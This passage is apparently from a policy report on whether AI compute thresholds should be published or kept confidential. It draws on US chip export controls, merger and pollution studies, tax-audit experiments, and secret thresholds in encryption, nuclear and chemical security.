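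## How firms respond to published lines and uncertain enforcement

The formal models predict that firms will stop just short of a published cut-off when crossing it is costly. The closest real test comes from US export controls on the chips used to train AI. Since October 2022 the US government has published numerical limits on the chips that companies can sell to China without a licence, and has changed them several times. Chip makers publish their products' specifications, so anyone can compare a product with the rule that applied when it went on sale. There is much less data on AI developers, and the best-designed studies of published thresholds and predictable checks come from merger control and air pollution.

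### The A800 and the limits of October 2022

The first limits appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions: it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, and it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power:

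score = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

In the rule's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same score. The bureau used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. It presumed it would refuse most licence applications.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both conditions. Nvidia's datasheet lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, 4% over the processing cut-off. It also lists a link speed of 600 GB/s, exactly the cut-off. This close fit suggests that officials had the A100 in mind when they chose the cut-offs.

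Nvidia then made the A800 for China. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for server buyers, lists the same 312 trillion operations a second, but a link speed of 400 GB/s. The processing score was still above the cut-off, but the slower link took the chip outside the rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, Nvidia also built the H800, a version of its newer and much faster H100 with reduced communication. Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2 chips.

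Nvidia could have made the A800 comply by slowing its processor by about 4% instead of slowing its link. That would not have been enough for the H100, which was more than three times over the processing cut-off. A slower link made any chip compliant, however fast its processor, so the rule put no real limit on the processing power Nvidia could sell to China.

Link speed matters for training because developers spread a large run over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But US officials came to think that the slower link did little to hinder Chinese developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

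### A change of metric

The 2023 rule, released on 17 October, dropped link speed. It kept the cut-off of 4,800 for processing, now called total processing performance, and added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes density as a rough guide to how advanced a chip is, since better designs and manufacturing fit more computing into the same area. Officials also wanted to prevent a workaround in which a buyer combined many small chips to match one restricted chip. The rule set two levels of control for data-centre chips:

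| Treatment | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| Advance notice | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The A800 now needed a full licence whatever its link speed, because its score was 4,992. DIGITIMES (2023) lists it among the chips covered by the change, along with the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The first rule had left chips like the A800 unrestricted for about 13 months.

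The RTX 4090 shows how hard it is to write a wider rule. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the processing cut-off to 1,600, but this alone would have caught discontinued chips and gaming cards they did not want to control. Officials used density to separate old chips from new ones, and treated chips more leniently if the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centres. These refinements made the rule harder to apply. CSET checked more than 100 chips to see which needed a licence, and could not calculate the density of some because it could not find their area.

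The requirement for advance notice dealt directly with bunching. According to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, it covered chips that performed just below the restricted level. An exporter had to notify the bureau before shipping such a chip to China, and the bureau had 25 days to object. This resembles the gradual burden that Calfee and Craswell proposed. But it also created a new, lower line below which exporters did not have to give notice.

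### The H20

Nvidia's next main chip for China, the H20, was just below the new threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU* lists its total processing performance as 2,368 and its density as 2.90. At that density, a chip avoided the notice requirement only if its performance was below 2,400, so the H20 was 1.3% under the limit.

The two figures also indicate that the performance cut-off determined the design. Dividing 2,368 by 2.90 gives a chip area of about 817 square millimetres. A chip of that size would have reached the density cut-off of 3.2 only at a performance of about 2,610, so Nvidia had room to spare on density but almost none on performance. Nvidia had responded to the first rule by slowing the link and leaving the processor unchanged, but the second rule forced it to reduce the processor's performance, which it did by almost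 exactly the amount required.

Nvidia adapted quickly. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reported that the company already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. It described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

One of the three chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model rather than training one). IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that inference usually depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. The 2023 rule limited calculation speed and density but not memory speed, so Nvidia could sell a chip that met the limits and was still fast at inference.

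The government stopped exports of the H20 with an unpublished letter in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials were now controlling memory bandwidth, but they defined the limit by reference to a product instead of publishing a number.

Nvidia had followed the published rule, but the change left it without enough customers for its H20 stock and purchase commitments, and it took a $4.5 billion charge (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, so a chip designed around a published cut-off had become a large business. The loss also supports the critics' argument about planning, because companies commit billions of dollars on the assumption that a published line will stay in place for a while.

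### Numbers drawn around existing chips

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China. IFP called the chip almost six times as powerful as the H20, and its total processing performance is 6.7 times the H20's. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance and 6,500 GB/s in memory bandwidth. This made memory bandwidth a published limit, more than two years after Nvidia took advantage of its absence with the H20.

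The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, lists scores of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X. That puts AMD's chip 1% below the new cut-off, even closer than the H20 was to the old one. This is not evidence of avoidance, because AMD launched the MI325X before the rule existed. Officials evidently set the cut-off just high enough to include it.

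| Chip | Specification | Cut-off | Distance | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 and 600 GB/s | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | 4% over, and exactly on the line | Chip |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (2022) | 33% under | Cut-off |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,400 (2023) | 1.3% under | Cut-off |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 21,000 (2026) | 1% under | Chip |

The January rule also required independent testing in the United States and checks on buyers, and it capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to US customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A cap on quantity addresses IFP's objection to all limits on single chips, that buyers can connect more of the weaker ones. IFP estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% extra cost.

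From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data cited in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. But Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing was restricting imports to help its own chip makers. In November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without giving a reason. By then, the supply of chips depended more on decisions in Washington, Beijing and Nvidia's head office than on whether a product was just above or below a threshold.

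The newest threshold applies to whole data centres. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in countries such as Singapore, where data centres could buy restricted chips without a licence. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12,000,000 in combined total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This limit equals about 758 H200s. TechCrunch calculated 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

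The rule adds up "linked data centers" that share work, so an operator cannot stay under the line by dividing its chips between buildings. The bureau can also notify a company individually that a shipment needs a licence, even if the published number would not require one. The EU's system for AI models similarly combines a public number with a power to act below it. It is too early to tell whether data centres will settle at 750 chips per Chinese customer.

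Some buyers broke the rules. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China, Reuters reports. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Smuggling is a different problem from the A800 and H20, which were legal. Smugglers already know that the chips are over the line, so hiding the cut-off would not stop them.

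### AI developers and training compute

AI developers face a similar choice at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but bunching is hard to measure there because it takes a large number of cases, and only a few dozen models have come near these thresholds. Outsiders also have to estimate the training compute of most of them. If an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure might be anything from 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25, so outsiders can't tell whether the model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

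The EU's line of 10^25 FLOP has not stopped leading developers from building larger models. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025. However, developers trained all of these before the EU's duties began to apply in August of that year, and the count doesn't show whether other developers stopped short of the line.

A developer's refusal to disclose training compute is weak evidence that it is avoiding a regulatory threshold, because developers had commercial reasons to withhold the figure before they had legal ones. OpenAI left it out of the GPT-4 technical report in March 2023, citing competition and safety, seven months before President Biden's order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations and more than a year before the EU adopted its AI Act.

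Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models don't look like bunching either, because many of the models were far below 10^26 operations rather than just under it. Better training methods are a simpler explanation for the low figures. Anthropic would also gain little from avoiding the threshold in California, where one model over it brings the developer under the law.

The Commission is only slightly better placed than outside researchers to study whether developers hold models below the threshold to avoid regulation. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission's records are less complete for models below the threshold, where avoidance would appear. Developers could also use the guidelines' exemption for "parent" models to stay under the threshold without training a weaker model. The known facts neither establish nor rule out that a developer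 has held a model below a legal threshold.

### Mergers after the line moved

Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) takes advantage of a sudden change in US merger law. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government of large mergers before completing them. In February 2001, the main size threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted thousands of deals.

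Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. He also separated mergers between competitors, which can raise prices, from other mergers. A shift caused by the economy alone should have affected large and small deals, and both types of merger, in broadly the same way.

Congress changed only which mergers companies had to report, and the government kept its full power to challenge the newly exempt ones. Even so, investigations of exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors in the exempt range then rose sharply compared with the other groups, and companies behaved as if Congress had also relaxed the ban on harmful mergers.

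A threshold for reviewing AI models could have the same effect, since officials would probably give little attention to a model that no developer had to report. Wollmann's study also bears on the increases-only rule in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, because it measures what can happen after a threshold is raised. It does not show whether a hidden threshold would have worked better, and a merger law could hardly use one, because companies have to know whether to file.

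### Pollution on unwatched days

A published schedule of checks can cause avoidance even if the standard is sound. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) studied US air quality monitors that take a sample once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Zou used satellite data, which also cover the other five days, to compare particle pollution near the monitors on sampling days and on unwatched days.

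Pollution was about 1.6% lower on sampling days. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so people were probably adjusting to the schedule. The gap was larger when an area risked breaking the federal standard, and local governments issued more air quality warnings on sampling days. Some of the adjustment therefore seems to have come from the authorities responsible for meeting the standard, not only from polluting firms.

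The effect is small on average, perhaps because a factory or a city can shift only a little of its pollution by a day or two. An AI developer could change more between a test and a release, for example by training the model further after officials have examined it. Zou's result supports irregular or continuous checks. It gives no reason to hide the air quality standard, which was public throughout and was not what people exploited.

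### Unsure of the check or unsure of the rule

Taxpayers may know exactly what they owe but not whether anyone will check, or they may not know what the rules require. Either kind of uncertainty could make them more careful, but a careful taxpayer can be sure of having complied only when they know what the rules require.

In *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (1992), James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee tested in a laboratory how uncertainty affects tax compliance. Participants received an income, decided how much of it to declare, and paid a fine if a random audit found they had declared too little. In some sessions they knew the tax rate, the fine and the chance of an audit, while in others one of these was uncertain but had the same average.

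Uncertainty made participants declare more when they received nothing in return for their taxes, but less when the taxes paid for a benefit that the whole group shared. Secrecy can therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on whether people regard the system as a burden or as something they also gain from. A voluntary AI review meant to protect everyone's computer networks is partly a burden and partly a shared benefit. The experiment is only a rough guide to what developers would do, because its participants were playing for small sums and had no lawyers to advise them on the rules.

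A field experiment in Denmark dealt only with uncertainty about audits, since the tax law was the same for everyone. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the country's tax authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Some received a letter saying that the authority would certainly audit their next return, others received a letter giving the chance as 50%, and the rest received no letter. The letters led people to report more income, and the threat of a certain audit had a stronger effect than the 50% threat.

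Kleven and colleagues also found very little evasion on wages and other income that employers and banks reported separately to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. If the same holds for AI, a second record of a training run, such as one from the cloud company that supplied the chips, would deter false compute figures more reliably than uncertainty about an audit.

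Letters can also have the opposite effect on people with good advisers. In an earlier experiment in Minnesota, Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian (2001) found that taxpayers on low and middle incomes reported more when warned that their returns would be closely examined, while those on high incomes reported less than similar people who had received no warning. The researchers suggested that wealthy taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation and begin with a low offer. Large AI developers may respond more like these wealthy taxpayers, because they have lawyers and regular contact with officials.

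Uncertainty about a rule can make firms too cautious, and the chip controls provide some evidence of this. One company commenting on the 2022 limits warned that smaller firms unable to follow them would "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales, though this was a forecast by an interested party. The bureau denied that only experts could understand the rule, but simplified the calculation anyway. CSET describes how factories that make chips to other companies' designs actually behave. These factories can't calculate total processing performance from a customer's design files, yet they are liable if they know that a chip breaks the rules. CSET says that firms in this position often go many steps beyond what the regulations require.

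The cut-off in that case was public, yet uncertainty about the customer's product was enough to make factories cautious. A developer that knows neither the cut-off nor how its own model will score faces more uncertainty, but the US process doesn't make it liable for a wrong guess, so it has much less pressure to over-comply.

### How much better metrics reduced avoidance

The chip controls show roughly how much a better metric can achieve without secrecy. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could sell China the H800, which had the same score as the H100, about 15,800. Under the 2023 rule, its main unlicensed chip scored 2,368. The change of metric therefore cut the processing power of a legal chip by about 85%. Nvidia still designed its chip to fit the threshold, but that chip was much less useful for training.

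The improvement took a year and did not extend to inference. Officials did not restrict the H20 until 18 months after the 2023 rule. CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to have to update the rules every year. Faster revision would shorten each period of legal avoidance but cause more losses like Nvidia's $4.5 billion. Longer notice would reduce those losses but give Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment, which is why the bureau rejected a six-month delay for the 2022 rule.

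The H20 letter is the closest example in this history to a secret threshold, and it ended sales almost immediately. But officials wrote it after the chip was on the market, when they already knew which product they wanted to stop. Nvidia never had to guess at a hidden cut-off while designing a chip. The letter is therefore evidence that unpublished orders can close a gap quickly, but not that a hidden threshold would have prevented the gap.

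These comparisons depend mostly on one company, Nvidia, and nobody knows what it would have sold without the limits. Still, they fit the results on pollution and mergers. Avoidance was slight where people could only move some pollution by a day, and much larger where a company could choose the regulated quantity in advance, as Nvidia could with link speed. AI developers also choose how much training compute to use, so if they have a strong enough reason to avoid a compute threshold, they are more likely to behave like Nvidia than like the cities in Zou's study.

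## Confidential thresholds in encryption, nuclear and chemical security

Nvidia could design chips to fit the US limits because the limits were public. US officials kept thresholds partly or wholly secret for years in three older fields: exports of encryption software, the defence of nuclear power plants, and security at chemical plants. All three regimes lasted long enough for outsiders to learn a good deal about how they worked.

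### Encryption exports

In the 1980s, American companies that wanted to sell encryption software abroad had no published threshold to design for. US regulations classed encryption as a weapon, so companies needed permission from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's advice. *Code Words* (1992), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described the result as an effective ban that had stopped even antivirus software. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee also unofficially warned an engineers' institute that a talk by Stanford researchers on a new kind of encryption could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway.

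The NSA gathers intelligence from foreign communications, which encryption makes harder to read. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) summarised the NSA and FBI's argument that, without limits, terrorists and hostile states could communicate freely using American products. The National Research Council saw a conflict between this concern and businesses' need to protect their own information.

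The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, a secret number that unlocks the message. Anyone who intercepts a message can try every possible key until one works. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work:

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

2^56 ≈ 72,000 trillion keys

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, negotiated with the NSA for terms its members could rely on. A June message on an engineers' mailing list, *Re: PEM and the NSA/SPA draft agreement* (1992), said the talks had fallen through at about the time they became public. If so, they soon resumed, because the association and the Bush administration reached an agreement on 17 July. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, reported that the State Department would approve any program that used either of two commercial algorithms, RC2 and RC4, with a key of "less than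 40 bits". In practice, products with 40-bit keys also qualified. Officials also set up special reviews of seven or 15 days for these products.

A company could now look up the cut-off, but the government did not explain why it was 40 bits. The obvious guess was that the NSA could break keys of that length. Publishing a cut-off therefore reveals more in encryption than in most fields, because the number is a clue to what the agency can do. Critics told Garfinkel that 40-bit keys gave users a false sense of security.

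Companies designed products to meet the limit, much as Nvidia later did. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a key from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, solved the 40-bit challenge in three and a half hours with about 250 university workstations.

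Goldberg's machines tested about 100 billion keys an hour, so they could have tried every 40-bit key in 11 hours and every 56-bit key in about 82 years. But 18 months later, in July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine was thousands of times faster because its hardware was designed for this one job, not because ordinary computers had improved that much.

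| Date | Key length open to general export | Main condition | What outsiders had broken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | 40 bits | Short review | No public break |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | Exporter commits to "key recovery" | 40 bits, in eight days |
| September 1998 | 56 bits | One technical review | 56 bits, in 56 hours |
| January 2000 | Any length | One technical review | 56 bits, in under a day |

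Key recovery meant building products so that the authorities could obtain a user's key. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, in late 1996 the government let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to building key recovery products, and moved licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In 1998 it announced that it was dropping the recovery condition for 56-bit products, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had shown that 56-bit keys were too short to be secure. Under the new terms, listed in FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, a company could sell these products to all but seven countries after a single review.

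In September 1999 the government announced that it would drop the limit on key length for exports to most customers but still require a technical review. It issued the rules in January 2000. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the simplest treatment to mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, after a 30-day review.

The published 40-bit limit remained the general limit for more than four years, although outsiders had broken it after three. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted weak keys from the era of export limits, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. Secrecy would not have prevented this, because the problem was requiring weak products at all. A secret 40-bit limit would have become obsolete just as quickly, and officials would have faced less pressure to change it because nobody could have held a public contest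 to break it.

### The attack a nuclear plant must repel

A nuclear power plant must be able to defend itself against an attack described in a confidential standard called the "design basis threat." The standard specifies the number of attackers, their weapons and tactics, and the size of a vehicle bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote the first version in the late 1970s. It added the vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, one of them the first attack on the World Trade Center, and revised the whole standard in April 2003 in response to the attacks of September 2001.

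The published regulations give only an outline of the threat, mentioning several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. The NRC sent the actual numbers to plant operators in orders and withholds them from the public as "safeguards information", so people living near the plants do not know exactly what the operators have to defend against. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) observed in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that this made it difficult for the NRC to calm public concern about security.

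GAO's auditors had access to the secret details and wrote both a classified and a public version of their report. They judged the NRC's method of revising the threat generally logical. A small intelligence staff screened each possible weapon or tactic, asking which groups had used it, how often, against what sort of target, and whether terrorists could buy it. The staff also conferred with the Department of Energy, which guards similar sites. The commissioners then decided by majority vote.

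After its analysis and before the vote, the staff consulted privately on a draft. In January 2003 it sent the draft to the plant operators, their trade association (the Nuclear Energy Institute), other federal agencies and the affected states. The trade association objected to several items, often with cost estimates. It estimated that defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially and up to $2 million a year afterwards. Across 65 sites, that comes to $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year. The association said the industry had spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements since September 2001.

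After these comments, the staff reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the association had proposed and removed several of the weapons it had objected to. They kept one of the others, which terrorists around the world had used since the 1970s, but the commissioners then removed it along with another weapon. The commissioners also lowered the weight of equipment that each attacker might carry. The industry lost some arguments, such as its opposition to including a violent insider, although the commissioners decided that background checks and drug tests could make such an insider less likely.

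GAO found that the process "created the appearance" that the changes were based on what companies considered affordable rather than on the threat, though it did not find that the industry had dictated them. The same staff had analysed the intelligence and collected the industry's objections at the same time. GAO also criticised the commissioners for having no written criteria for what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. A 1967 rule, prompted by fear of an attack from Cuba, excused plants from resisting an "enemy of the United States", but the commissioners had never defined which weapons would identify an attacker as such an enemy.

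The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what was reasonable to require. Officials said they had deliberately combined the two jobs to finish faster after the 2001 attacks. They resisted written criteria because these would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and argued that the voting record already explained each decision. In its formal comments, the NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations.

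Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the public report does not name the weapons. Two facts favour GAO's concern. The auditors thought the staff had a strong intelligence case for the two weapons the commissioners removed, and the Department of Energy's standard for comparable sites included weapons that the NRC's did not. Danielle Brian, then director of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told Congress that the report showed inappropriate industry influence, but GAO had reported only the appearance of such influence and an opportunity for it.

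Some plants lacked the land to put barriers far enough away to withstand the larger bomb. One commissioner had suggested exempting those plants and keeping the larger bomb in the general standard, instead of lowering the standard for everyone. This would have separated the question of how big a bomb to expect from the question of which plants could withstand it.

The NRC did change its procedure. According to GAO's later record of its recommendations, the intelligence staff must now give senior managers a first assessment before anyone collects feedback, and a different branch handles the industry's comments. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress also required the NRC to revise its definition of the threat through public rulemaking and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), to consider 12 factors, including large explosives, attackers who knew the plant well, and attacks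 on shipments of spent fuel. Changes in the public draft included attacks by water and a vehicle bomb combined with a ground assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The NRC completed the rule in 2007. The public can now comment on the outline of the threat, but the NRC still withholds the numbers.

NRC inspectors also test the plants' defences by staging mock assaults, using no more attackers or firepower than the design basis threat allows. The operator knows those limits but not the plan of attack. In one exercise, GAO noticed a lapse in secrecy that might have let the guards learn the plan and perform better.

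### Chemical plants and the two-stage screen

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards are the closest precedent for De Mooy's proposal of a public screen followed by a confidential assessment. Congress authorised the programme in a 2006 spending law, out of concern that terrorists might release toxic chemicals or steal them to make weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the main rule in April 2007 and a list of 322 chemicals that November, with a threshold quantity for each. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) sets out the steps that followed:

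| Step | Who acts | What the facility can see |
|---|---|---|
| Compare stocks with the 322 listed quantities | Facility | Everything: the list is public |
| Report chemicals, amounts and location in an online form, the "Top-Screen" | Facility | The questions |
| Decide whether the facility is high-risk and assign a preliminary tier | DHS | The tier, not the cut-offs |
| Submit a security vulnerability assessment | Facility | The questions |
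| Confirm or drop the high-risk label and assign a final tier from 1 (highest) to 4 | DHS | The tier, not the cut-offs |
| Write a security plan that meets 18 performance standards | Facility | The standards |
| Authorise the plan, inspect the site, approve the plan | DHS | The result |

At the first stage, a company could look up each chemical in its warehouse and know the same day whether it had to file, without any judgement by an official. DHS began reviewing the submissions of about 40,000 facilities in July 2007, and by January 2013 it had classed about 4,400 of them as high-risk. The rest, roughly nine in ten, had no further duty after the screen and the first assessment.

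At the second stage, DHS calculated a risk score for each facility. Its basic formula was public:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability the likelihood that an attack would succeed, and consequence the harm it would do. DHS used three models, one each for chemicals that terrorists might release on site, steal, or sabotage so that they gave off gas elsewhere. A facility's final tier was the highest that any of its chemicals received. DHS classified the scores that separated one tier from the next, so a company could not tell whether it had narrowly missed a lower tier or how much it would have to change to reach one.

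In practice, the calculation was much cruder than the formula. DHS treated every facility as equally vulnerable because it did not trust what companies reported about their own security. For the 90% of ranked facilities where the concern was theft, it also left out threat, so only the third factor, estimated consequence, could make their scores differ. DHS counted only deaths and injuries as consequences, although its own rule also called for considering economic damage.

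### An error that only the operators of the model could see

Between late 2009 and spring 2010, DHS put about 600 facilities through a model with faulty inputs. The fullest account is a House committee staff memo, reproduced in the MTSA News blog post *Information on Problems with CFATS Program, Care of Chemical Facility Security News* (2012). According to the memo, programme officials noticed the problem in May 2010 and consciously chose not to tell anyone. DHS corrected the rankings on 27 June 2011, moving 148 facilities to a lower tier and releasing 99 from the programme. Another 175 kept their tier but had the risk of individual chemicals reduced, and 41 still needed checking. These groups total 463 facilities, and the memo does not account for the rest.

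Rand Beers, the senior DHS official responsible, gave a milder account under oath in February 2012, printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Evaluating Internal Operation and Implementation of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2012). He said the people who saw the problem in May 2010 thought they had solved it and had informed their superiors. A new acting director ordered a review in 2011 that found the error again, and Beers learned of it that June. According to GAO, contracting officials responsible for running the model had told managers about it in February 2011. In both the memo and Beers's account, the first sign of trouble came in May 2010, about 13 months before the correction. When Beers testified to the same subcommittee on 31 March 2011 about the number of high-risk facilities, he did not know that hundreds of rankings were in doubt.

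The error made facilities look more dangerous than they were. Chemical Facility Security News (2011), a specialist blog, reported that DHS assured companies in July 2011 that none would move to a higher-risk tier. About 100 businesses had been subject to rules that should never have applied to them, and some may have paid for fences, guards or alarms they did not need. They had reason to object, but each could see only its own tier, not the score behind it, and had no way of learning that hundreds of other sites had the same problem.

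DHS had told committee staff about the error by July 2011, so the correction did not depend on the leak five months later, which concerned the whole programme. Beers had asked the new director, Penny Anderson, and her deputy, David Wulf, for a frank assessment. Their memo of November 2011 described unqualified staff, poor training and an overcomplicated system for reviewing security plans, and it reached Fox News in December. By then, companies had submitted about 4,200 security plans, and DHS had not given final approval to any.

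Members of both parties said at the hearing that they had known nothing of this. Henry Waxman, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the committee had just backed a bill to extend the programme for seven years. Not every improvement resulted from the leak, since the number of plans with conditional authorisation rose from 10 to 53 between late November 2011 and late January 2012 under an interim procedure that DHS had started before the story broke. The leak's clearest effect was on oversight, as GAO began a series of reviews. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the leak revealed the ranking cut-offs.

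Those reviews found further mistakes. In October 2012 officials discovered that the model had left out population density for about 150 facilities in places such as Alaska and Puerto Rico, though this did not change any final tiers. In 2013 GAO found that DHS was using five-year-old threat data without realising it. GAO also estimated that reviewing the backlog of security plans would take another seven to nine years. An expert panel that DHS commissioned the same year found that one formula treated crowded areas as less threatened than empty ones. DHS could not explain why some parts of the method existed, partly because it had never obtained the documentation from a contractor that had helped design the method.

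Incompetence would have done damage under any rules, but secrecy also kept out people who might have noticed these failures. When companies asked about their tiers, DHS sometimes answered that the reasons were classified. Chemical Facility Security News (2013) called this answer a smokescreen after GAO showed how little threat information the rankings used. The tier cut-offs were in fact classified, and DHS did use some location-based threat data for a tenth of the ranked facilities, so "smokescreen" overstates the case. For the other nine-tenths, though, the model contained no secret threat intelligence to withhold from the companies.

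DHS eventually fixed much of the method. In 2015 GAO was still criticising the method for relying on companies' unverified figures for how far a toxic cloud could travel. By 2018 DHS had introduced checks on those figures and adopted most of the expert panel's findings, according to HSToday's *GAO: DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability*. Even then, GAO wanted DHS to start measuring whether the programme had made high-risk facilities less vulnerable.

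The programme's legal basis was always temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* shows that Congress was debating another renewal before any facility had completed the process. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a further extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The law lapsed on 28 July, after the programme's worst ranking errors had been corrected. DHS could no longer require facilities to report their chemicals or carry out their plans.

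### What carries over to AI models

| | Encryption exports | Nuclear plants | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from firms | Criteria until 1992; reasons afterwards | Plan of each mock attack | Cut-offs between tiers |
| Hidden from the public | The same | Details of the threat as well | The cut-offs and most facilities' tiers |
| Who decided | State, later Commerce, with NSA advice | Five commissioners, by vote | A DHS division, using contractors |
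| Who exposed the weakness | Researchers and a student | Auditors with access to the secrets | Contractors, then auditors and experts |
| What happened to the cut-off | Government abandoned it | Remains secret | Law lapsed in 2023 |

A regulator can keep a threshold from the public and still share it with the companies that have to act on it, as the NRC did when it sent the details to the operators of all 65 nuclear sites. The NSA would have far fewer companies to deal with and could give each of them the threshold under a confidentiality agreement. In 2026, by contrast, the government briefed only some developers.

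A nuclear plant, however, cannot escape the design basis threat by being smaller or weaker, so its operator can use the details only to prepare. The AI threshold determines whether a review applies at all, and a developer that knows the threshold might stay just below it. The nuclear precedent is therefore a good argument for telling developers what a review requires, but a weaker one for telling them the exact threshold.

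The public screen for chemicals produced this kind of avoidance. Beers told the House committee that more than 1,600 facilities had got rid of their listed chemicals and another 700 had reduced them enough to leave the programme, which then covered about twice that total, 4,500. Congress surely wanted some of this, because removing chlorine from a plant removes the risk of a chlorine leak there. But a company could also switch to an unlisted chemical, or order smaller deliveries more often, which shifts the risk to road transport. DHS did not ask the companies which of these changes they had made. Officials who used a compute screen for AI would likewise need to check what happens to models that stay below the threshold, because developers can add abilities after training.

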